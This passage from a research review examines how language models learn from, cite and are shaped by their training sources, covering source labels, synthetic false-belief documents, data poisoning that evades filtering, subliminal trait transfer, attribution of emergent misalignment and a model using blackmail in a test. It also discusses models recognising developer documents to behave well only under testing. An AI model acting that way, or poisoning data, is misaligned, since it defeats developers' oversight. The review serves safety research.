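The classifier did slightly better than DebugLM, although it had no access to the model that wrote the responses. Even counting shared words worked almost as well. The five datasets are so different that a person could probably sort most of the responses by topic and format.

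In reply, the researchers also tested DebugLM on two-option multiple-choice questions made from the medical and misconception datasets, which it had to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still usually gave the right tag, while the outside tools failed, scoring close to zero on the misconceptions. The researchers take this as proof that the model has internalised where its knowledge came from.

However, the comparison was unfair because the outside tools saw only the letter, which contains almost no information about its source, while DebugLM also saw the question, whose topic could reveal the dataset. The test does show that DebugLM doesn't depend on the style of the answer.

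Another test used questions that combined information from two tagged sources. Over ten attempts per question, DebugLM produced both correct tags at least once for more than 99% of questions, compared with about 95% for the classifier. But the scoring didn't penalize wrong tags, and only 30% of the Llama model's answers were correct. So the model could often produce the correct tags for questions it answered incorrectly, which again suggests that the question alone was enough to identify the sources.

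Before this training, the Qwen model already answered 77.1% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 78.2% correctly and tagged every answer as coming from WMDP, although it would probably have gotten most of them right without that dataset. The tag identified the kind of question, but the model must have learned much of the relevant knowledge during its original pretraining, which had no tag.

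CitePretrain has a similar problem. On scientific questions, its 7-billion-parameter model's citation precision rose from 0.6% without indexing to 32.6% with active indexing, but its answer accuracy barely changed, from 65.9 to 66.6. The model mostly learned to cite papers for things it could already answer. A correct citation might name the paper where the model first learned the fact, or another paper that states it.

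The random-number test by Khalifa and colleagues is still the best evidence that a model can recall a source instead of inferring it. But recalling which identifier went with a fact is different from knowing what caused an answer. In the moon example, a model might correctly recall the encyclopedia entry even though its answer didn't depend on that entry alone.

### Testing reports against causal influence

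Neither CitePretrain nor DebugLM checked its reports by removing the named source and retraining. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the documents with identifiers may not be the ones that influenced an answer. They argue that active indexing makes the two match more closely because the model sees each fact alongside its source. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on information in the prompt. They asked models questions along with a suggested answer, and told them to state whether they had relied on the suggestion. They then asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as having influenced the model if the model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as having had no influence if the model had not given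 the suggested answer at first, or gave it in at least three of the repeats.

They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions a model acknowledged and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. A model that always or never credited the suggestion would score 0.5. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. But after Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own responses, with corrected statements about what it had relied on, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

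The same approach could work for training data, except that removing a source would mean retraining the model. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Take a set of fictional documents, such as the one in CitePretrain, and add copies or paraphrases so that some facts appear in one document and others in two or more. Give each document a random identifier, so that its content doesn't reveal its source.
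2. Train a model to answer questions and cite these identifiers. Include questions it could already answer, and teach it to report that those answers came from none of the tagged documents.
3. Ask it new questions, and record its answers and the sources it names.
4. Retrain it from the same starting point many times, each time leaving out a random half of the documents and any synthetic examples made from them.
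5. Count a report as correct if the answer usually disappears when all the named documents are missing, and usually survives when only other documents are.

Active indexing adds synthetic examples that repeat each fact many more times than the original document does. If these examples stayed in the training data, the model could still learn the fact after the document was removed.

Cases where support and influence differ would be the most informative. If a fact appears in two documents, the correct report would name both. Naming only one would be wrong by this test, because the model would still give the answer without that document. For a fact the model could already state, naming any tagged document would be wrong, even if that document stated the fact.

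If each retrained model leaves out a random half of the documents, as in the work on datamodels, every model can be used to test every question. With 50 retrained models, about 25 would lack any given document, and about 12 would lack both documents for a fact that appeared in two. If training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, each run on CitePretrain's fictional documents, with 16 times as much synthetic text, would take roughly 15 GPU-hours. All 50 runs would take less than 800 GPU-hours, or about two and a half times the largest single training run in CitePretrain.

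## How does knowing the source change what a model learns?

Researchers can put a source label before each document and leave the label out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it. The model still uses the label as context while it learns to predict the document, which means the label can change what it learns.

Suppose that a document begins "The moon is made of". On a joke site the next word is "cheese" half the time, and in an encyclopedia 1% of the time. If both sources are equally likely, a model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "cheese" a probability of 25.5%, which is wrong for both. In general, if *x* is the text so far, *w* is the next word and *s* is a source, the best prediction without a label is

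$$P(w\mid x)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid x)\,P(w\mid x,s)$$

A label tells the model what *s* is, so it only has to learn the last factor.

### Labels in pretraining

Large training sets mix sources of very different quality, and more text doesn't always produce a better model. In *Source Prompt*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out that a T5 model trained on 20 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books scored 73.24 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, while one trained on 745 gigabytes of web text scored 71.36.

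To fix this, they put the name of the source, such as "News", in front of each text. They trained a T5 model on Chinese financial documents, including company announcements, news and investor forums, then fine-tuned it on eight financial tasks. Its average score rose from 71.76 to 74.67 when only the pretraining texts had source labels. A BERT model gained nothing from labels in pretraining alone, but its average rose from 62.42 to 67.36 when the fine-tuning texts had labels too. About four-fifths of that gain came from one of the five tasks used to test BERT.

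The wording of the labels hardly mattered. BERT scored 66.23 with arbitrary letters as labels and 67.63 with swapped names, such as news labelled as comments. T5 scored 75.88 when each fine-tuning text got a random label, slightly above its 74.97 with hand-chosen labels. The benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the sources apart during pretraining. The random-label result makes it doubtful that T5 needed the correct source during fine-tuning.

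Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web text, using web addresses as labels. Their method, MeCo, has two stages:

1. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document begins with the domain name of the website it came from. The program computes the loss only on the document itself.
2. For the last 10%, called the cool-down, the model trains on documents without labels, so that it also works when a prompt has none.

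A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used a third less data. Without the cool-down, the final stage of training that omits the labels, a model averaged only 50.3% when tested without labels, compared with 55.7% for a standard model trained on the same number of tokens.

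The claim that MeCo needs a third less data rests on a difference of one percentage point, with one training run for each method. Half of that difference came from a single test, and scores fell on three others. But Gao and colleagues also found gains with models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with two other datasets.

As in Xu and colleagues' work, the meaning of the labels did not matter. Replacing every domain name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%, and short descriptions of each document's topic gave 56.6%. Labels seem to work by showing the model which documents belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may then learn to prioritise useful groups, or may organise what it learns better.

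### When labels fail to help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, and their version of MeCo averaged 46.7% on nine tests, the same as standard training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain this. The average rose to 47.8% when they instead mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training and used full web addresses, and this model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard one.

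This gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without them, the model with labels averaged 46.9% and the standard model 46.7%.

Studies also disagree about labels that rate a document's quality. Fan and colleagues found that quality scores didn't speed up training, and that adding them to web addresses removed the addresses' benefit. A later study, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that fine-grained quality scores worked as well as addresses, while coarse ones made no difference. Using both scores and addresses brought no further gain.

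*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the dependence on worked examples. The researchers generated sentences from 32 artificial grammars. Each grammar resulted from five choices between two sets of rules, and a label could reveal some or all of these choices. Half of the training sentences had labels, and the other half had blanks instead. The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of unlabeled sentences and measured how often it completed them grammatically.

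| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

A model trained without labels must learn to infer the source from the text, which is the factor *P*(*s* | *x*) in the formula above. Labelled sentences don't train this ability. Higuchi and colleagues used a probe to look for the grammar in the models' hidden states. After five tokens, the probe did no better than chance in models trained with three or five choices revealed. With longer prompts, most of the difference disappeared.

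Five worked examples make a prompt much longer, which would help a model in the same way. An everyday question contains far more clues than five symbols from an artificial grammar, so labels are unlikely to do as much damage in practice. But people often ask chat assistants short questions, and a developer who tested a model only on long prompts could miss the problem.

### Learning more from reliable sources

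Standard pretraining provides no source labels, so a model has to distinguish sources mainly by their style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out. The paper suggests that models trained with source labels might learn to judge sources better.

Labels can affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on data that was seven-eighths junk and measured how much of the useful remainder they retained per parameter. Junk that resembled real knowledge severely reduced this amount unless training went on for much longer. Adding one special token to the useful documents, much as a domain name would mark a page from Wikipedia, recovered much of the loss. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times amid junk stored as much as one that saw it 100 times without junk.

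Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them. However, the useful data differed from the junk in how often its facts recurred, not in whether they were true. A model might also prioritize a propaganda site that repeated the same claims on every page.

Whether a model can learn that a source is accurate is a separate matter, which Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

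1. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source.
2. They fine-tuned the model on these definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with a second tag never did.
3. They fine-tuned it again on definitions of new aliases. Some had the first tag and some had the second, but there were no questions to show which were right.
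4. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions in line with definitions that had the reliable tag. The second round of training did not reward this, and the model learned to predict the words of definitions equally well with or without that tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a definition's gradient was more closely aligned with the gradients of its questions when the definition had the reliable tag, which may be why training on such definitions helped more.

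The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this exception.

A model that learns more from reliable sources might still be unable to cite them. After the first round of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used probes to look for the tag that each alias's definition had carried. The probes found the tag only when the alias came before it in the definition. With the usual word order, the tags affected what the model learned without leaving a record that the probes could find.

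### Documents labelled as false

Even if models can learn to trust a tag, they often fail to ignore a document that openly states that it is false, as Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not*. The researchers chose 24 false claims, some plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and others absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that treated it as true. The researchers then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They counted an answer as showing belief if it fitted the false claim better than the truth.

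The researchers repeated the training with a notice at the top of every document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. A longer notice that also listed the false statements did no better, and neither did one that said the document came from "Makebelievistan". Yet when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily recognised from the notice that the documents were false.

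Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar in a side experiment. They fine-tuned a model on definitions that used "is" or "is not" in place of the random tags. When they asked who an alias referred to, the model followed the "is" definitions more than the "is not" ones. But on questions about the person's life, such as what country they lived in, "is not" was at least as effective as "is" at making the model answer as if the alias belonged to that person.

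This may happen because the model is trained to predict every word of a document, and a short notice changes few of those predictions. The reliability tags were different because, in earlier training, one tag had appeared with useful information and the other hadn't. Slocum and colleagues' training included nothing similar that would lead the model to learn less from documents with a notice.

One method did prevent the model from believing the false claims. The researchers fine-tuned it on conversations that began with an instruction that listed the claims, labeled them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it normally treats as true. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

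They also found that labels can make a model less likely to bring up a false claim where it isn't relevant, even if the model still believes it. After training, models tended to mention the claim in answers to barely related questions. Putting the same tag at the start of every document, and leaving the tag out of the loss, made this much rarer without greatly weakening the belief.

These experiments concentrated about 20 million tokens on a single false claim during fine-tuning. A pretraining corpus would normally contain far fewer documents making that claim, along with others that contradict it. The results still suggest that a developer can't make false documents harmless by labelling them as false, at least when the claims are plausible.

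### Forged labels

If a label changes a model's behaviour, people may try to fake it. MeCo models respond to web addresses in the prompt, even invented ones. On a common-sense test given without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia website's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The address of an invented quiz site also raised the score by about six points. Putting Wikipedia's address in the prompt made the model's text less toxic, but someone could presumably use a different address to make the text more toxic.

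The experiment with random strings suggests a defence. Since the strings worked as well as real domain names, a developer could train the model with a random code for each website instead of its address. A user who typed Wikipedia's address would then not supply the label the model had learned. The developer would have to keep the codes secret, and could no longer steer the model with a readable name.

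Secret codes would not stop someone from putting false text on a trusted website before the developer's crawler visits, and that text would then carry the website's genuine label. Labelling individual pages or contributors instead of whole websites might limit the damage, but many of those labels would appear too rarely for the model to learn much about them.

Leaving labels out of the training data wouldn't avoid the problem either. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models trained on images and text already treat some news brands as more credible than others, and warns that people could exploit this to make content look trustworthy or to suppress it. The study covers only eight outlets, mostly English-language. It argues that developers can locate the part of the model responsible, which could help them detect and correct the effect.

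### Deference to trusted sources

A model could also learn to rely on a source so heavily that it ignores evidence against it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found signs of this when they made their tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers. But when the "reliable" tag was right 95% of the time and the "unreliable" one was wrong 95% of the time, the model followed the tags. It accepted false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though the answers in its training data showed which definitions were true.

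Agreement with other training data is also an imperfect sign of truth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a bad source could look reliable when it repeats common misconceptions or conspiracy theories, because many other documents seem to support it.

Further training can also make a model defer to its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used claims, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable, that the language model Qwen3-8B rejected unless they carried a special tag. After reinforcement learning, models from three families accepted between 74% and 100% of these claims without mentioning that they came from the prompt. The training was meant to make models believe claims in the prompt, so these figures show how far deference can go, but they don't show how much deference ordinary source labels would cause.

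Removing source labels would not make a model neutral. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources in a prompt contradict each other, models without special training favour the one with the better reputation, even when they can decline to answer. Asking models which sources they prefer is a poor check for this bias, because their replies often differ from their behaviour.

A more useful safeguard would be to include known errors from trusted sources in the training data, with their corrections, so the model also learns when a good source is wrong. The developer could then test the model on new errors labeled as coming from trusted sources. The 95% result suggests a few such errors wouldn't be enough, and nobody knows how many it would take in a real corpus.

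### Recognising the developer's own documents

Developers train models on documents written to shape their behaviour. A model that knew its sources might recognise these documents and learn less from them, or use the information in them about testing to behave well only during tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that if models absorb more from text that seems reliable, they might learn true facts about their own training and monitoring, and so become better at recognising their own situation.

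Slocum and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of training documents makes a model resist learning from them. Before fine-tuning a model on their false documents, they trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of an Anthropic article that describes the technique. The model still believed the false claims as strongly as it did without this extra training. Putting the article in the prompt of a model that already believed the claims didn't weaken its belief either. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic, but still came to believe their claims after training.

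So recognising a document as the developer's work doesn't by itself stop a model from learning from it. The experiment with pretending is less reassuring, because the model trained on false claims without coming to believe them. The researchers had told that model to pretend, but Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might decide to pretend without being told.

None of these experiments measured whether source labels change how a model behaves in a test. A model can suspect a test because the scenario is contrived or the wording is familiar, even if it doesn't know where any of its training data came from. So evidence that models suspect they are being tested doesn't show that source labels would make the problem worse.

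To test the effect of source labels, a developer could train two models on the same documents, including some that describe the developer's tests, and label the sources for only one model. The labels would be causing a problem if that model learned less from the developer's documents than the other did, or changed its behavior more when it had reason to think nobody was testing it.

The developer could leave descriptions of its tests out of the training data, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest for models that might exploit them. It could also leave its own documents unlabelled, but the model would then be trained with source labels on everything except the text written to shape its behaviour.

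## Does provenance help people oversee a model?

An investigation that traces an unwanted behaviour back to the training data has five steps:

1. Find the behaviour and work out when it appears.
2. Turn it into a query, meaning something an attribution method can measure, such as the model's loss on a set of bad responses.
3. Rank the training examples by their estimated contribution.
4. Delete, change or replace the examples at the top of the ranking.
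5. Train the model again on the new data, and compare it with a model retrained after the same change to random examples.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, follows a real case from start to finish. It studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers had published checkpoints from between its training stages. One late stage used pairs of responses to the same prompt and trained the model to prefer the accepted response to the rejected one. After this stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

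To build a query, the researchers collected 150 such requests. For each one, they took the hidden states for the later model's harmful response and subtracted those for the earlier model's refusal. They averaged these differences to get a direction representing the change from refusing to complying. They then computed the difference between the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the top pairs, the accepted response complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

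Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the training stage cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs, instead of removing them, cut the rate by 78%. But swapping also gives the model new examples of refusing, so the larger drop doesn't prove that the original pairs had done more harm.

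The largest reduction, 84%, relied on a dataset record of which language model wrote each response. Twenty models had written the responses, and the researchers left out the data from the four that contributed most to the problem. This may also have removed more data than the other interventions did.

Only the retraining tests whether the data caused the behaviour, and a convincing ranking can still fail this test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found features inside four models that controlled harmful behaviour, and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a language model had written from the same material did. The web documents might still have mattered during pretraining, which the researchers have yet to test.

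### Which bad examples do the damage?

If developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether some bad examples contribute more to it than others.

The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, whereas more than 95% of the original model's answers had been aligned.

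For the query, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. For example, three answers scoring 1, 4 and 7 would have weights of −3, 0 and 3. This largely cancelled out features that all the answers shared, such as being in English, and left the difference between aligned and misaligned answers.

The researchers ranked the examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Ranking the examples with WildGuard, the harmful-text classifier, worked less well. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least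 harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

When the researchers trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranked data, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment, even in the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the top tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the bottom tenth. Part of the difference arose because models trained on low-influence examples learned the bad career advice itself less thoroughly.

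This was a weak remedy. A model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still unusable, and a developer who knew that the whole dataset was bad would delete it. The experiment is more useful as evidence that influence scores can distinguish between examples that a classifier rates as equally harmful.

The scores also depended on the model. For car advice, the correlation between different models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two subjects it was sometimes negative. Filtering OLMo's training data generally worked better with its own scores than with scores from other models. But between training runs of the same model, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than Lee and colleagues found for pretraining. This may be because fine-tuning runs start from the same trained model.

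Paulo and colleagues could not explain why some examples did more damage. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) found a similar pattern in individual words. They scored each token in a set of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. In a Llama model, the high-scoring tokens were less often medical terms and more often expressions of unwarranted certainty. Leaving the high-scoring tokens out of the loss in a new fine-tuning run cut emergent misalignment by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while leaving out the same number of random tokens had no effect.

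### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An ordinary influence function explains a particular response, so the training examples it ranks highest may match incidental details of that response. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market, with asides about identity checks and free speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

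Their method replaces the response with a trait. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Let *v* be that direction and *a*(*q*, θ) the hidden state when the model processes a query *q*. The strength of the trait is then *v* · *a*(*q*, θ), and an influence function can estimate how extra weight on a training example *z* would change it:

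$$I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big[v\cdot a(q,\theta)\big]^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means that *z* strengthens the trait. For the revenge answer, this version pointed to training data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, wrong medical advice and mistakes in mathematics. On all four datasets, filtering with Concept Influence and then retraining changed how "evil" the model was more than filtering with standard influence functions did. But Concept Influence wasn't faster, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the standard method. Neither figure includes computing the inverse Hessian.

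The speed came from two approximations. Leaving out the Hessian and the gradients with respect to the weights reduces the full method to roughly a comparison of hidden states. Projection difference, which took 142 seconds, measures how much further the training response lies along *v* than the response the model would have given by itself. Vector filter measures only how far the training response lies along *v*. It took 57 seconds, about 20 times as fast as the full method. Both worked well when the training data resembled the trait, as misaligned opinions do. But vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have no obvious connection with evil.

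The fast method was good enough on real data. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. This is a modest test of safety because the full collection did little harm.

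### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores help a developer choose which examples to change. They studied abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention. One apparently helpful example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. An apparently harmful example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response made a vague comparison. The researchers took the top or bottom 2.5% of the ranking and deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Each time, they retrained from the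 same starting model with the data in the same order.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights did no better. Rewriting the responses in the examples worked much more reliably. The models abstained more often when the new responses declined to answer, and less often when the new responses gave an answer. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect. Luo and colleagues saw the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests.

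These results support using attribution to decide where to put new training examples. They don't show that the old responses caused the behaviour, because a rewritten response has a different gradient from the one that EK-FAC scored. That may not matter to a developer who only wants a better model, but the deletion test is the relevant one for finding out what went wrong, and it mostly failed here.

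### Traits inherited from a teacher model

Developers often train one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up traits that nobody can see in those responses. In one experiment described by Anthropic, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurred only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

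Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes it to a single vector that the student learns to add to its hidden states, reproducing the effect of the teacher's instructions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it results from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If they are right, the owl experiment may have little relevance to models trained in other ways.

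Training on numbers can change a model's behaviour even when the numbers don't come from a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers and used influence estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed the models' stated favourite animals. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe. No reader could have picked them out, because they had no meaning apart from their effect on a particular model.

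Inherited traits also appear in production models. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was sometimes confused about the date and that used blackmail in a contrived test. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these behaviours, but dropping those prompts did not. They conclude that both traits came largely from the teacher. Subliminal learning is one of seven explanations they considered for why filtering fails. Another is that some responses show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch.

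An attacker could use the same mechanism. Data poisoning means deliberately planting training data that gives a model an unwanted behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned datasets that people could not clean by filtering, even if they knew exactly how the poison had got in. Having another model paraphrase every example didn't help either.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used these datasets to test attribution. The poisoned responses came from a teacher that favoured Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and each had a clean counterpart. The researchers used their method, GradDiff, to look for the hidden trait without specifying it in advance. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, lists the themes GradDiff found as US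 politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These would give an investigator a good lead, although "US politics" is much broader than Reagan.

Once the researchers knew the trait, they could also find documents that carried it. In one test, the student mentioned the favoured subject in 63% of its responses. They then replaced 1% of the poisoned documents with their clean twins and retrained, choosing the documents in four ways. According to Barlark, the rate fell to these levels:

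| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| SwapMagic (their new method) | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Language model reading the documents | 54% |
| At random | 61% |

The gap between 31% and 54% is the clearest evidence that attribution can find influential documents that a reader would miss. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The same model, Gemma 3 12B, served as teacher and student, and a developer with a suspicious dataset would not normally have a clean counterpart for every document. Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of changing the data are much easier to estimate in this setup than in practice. Their early attempts in more realistic settings failed, and the methods took a lot of compute. So they have not shown that anyone can trace an inherited trait in a production model.

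An inspector who approves two datasets separately could also miss a problem that appears only when someone combines them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect in one dataset can cause misalignment in another, depending on the harmless examples around them. They worked with small models and datasets built for the study.

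### When reading the data works better

When bad training examples can be recognized by reading them, it is hard to find them more reliably than with a language model that reads each one. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. For each filtering method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

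| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in hidden states | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the examples | 97% | 0% |

Removing examples at random produced most of the improvement seen with EK-FAC, which is why the comparison in step five matters. EK-FAC removed slightly more bad examples than the method based on changes in hidden states, yet left about twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter much more than others.

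In Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, EK-FAC did better than a classifier, but every example was bad, so the classifier had little to separate. When they mixed good advice with bad, WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and filtering with it changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC.

Reading the data isn't necessarily cheap. For the 378,000 pairs in Goodfire's study, a language model judge cost about $500, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $30 for comparing hidden states, once the researchers had built the query. The cheapest method also reduced the harmful behaviour most when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

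None of the tools worked well for ordinary habits of style. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% of examples for each behaviour was generally no better than removing a random 10%, with any method. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", so removing 10% should have been ample for that behaviour. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make the model use bold text less.

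The researchers' best explanation is that the model had already learned most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act more consistently as an assistant. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal. Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. It didn't increase after training on code alone, it fell when they filtered the data, and it returned when they added the top-ranked examples to the coding problems. They used a small LoRA run on about 1% of the original fine-tuning data, so a full run might respond differently. But an investigator who searches only the data from the final training stage could miss the source of a habit.

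### Who needs to know the source?

These investigations required the training data, the model's weights and enough compute to retrain, all of which a developer has. None of them involved asking a model where its behaviour came from. It also helped to know which model wrote each training response, a kind of provenance that is easy to record. Using that record led to the largest reduction in Goodfire's study, and in Gemini's case changing the teacher worked but deleting prompts did not.

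A model that reported its sources could still save time. With tags like DebugLM's, a developer might learn within seconds which dataset to examine first. But such tags are tied to the contents of documents, and an inherited trait may have no visible connection with them. To report its source correctly, the owl-loving student would have to link its preference to lists of numbers that never mention owls, and nobody has shown that a model can do this.

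Self-reports are also least useful when the stakes are highest. If a developer suspects that a model is deceptive, the model's account of its own training also needs checking, and the developer would again have to change the data and retrain to check it. An outside auditor without the training data might have only the model's account and no way to test it. Giving the auditor access to the data and its records would help more than teaching the model to cite them.

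Oversight therefore depends on what the developer knows and whether the developer can practically test it. Testing is often feasible for a fine-tuning run. But if a large model acquired a behaviour in pretraining, the developer may have a ranked list of training examples that could have caused it and no practical way to test whether they did.

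## Does knowing the source make unlearning easier?

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The surest way is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use retraining as the standard. They define unlearning as successful if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the data would. They compare distributions because two training runs on identical data can produce different models.

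Attribution compares the same two models. Let θ̂ be the parameters of the trained model and θ̂₋F those of a model retrained without a set of documents *F*. For any output *f*,

$$f(\hat\theta_{-F})=f(\hat\theta)+\big[f(\hat\theta_{-F})-f(\hat\theta)\big]$$

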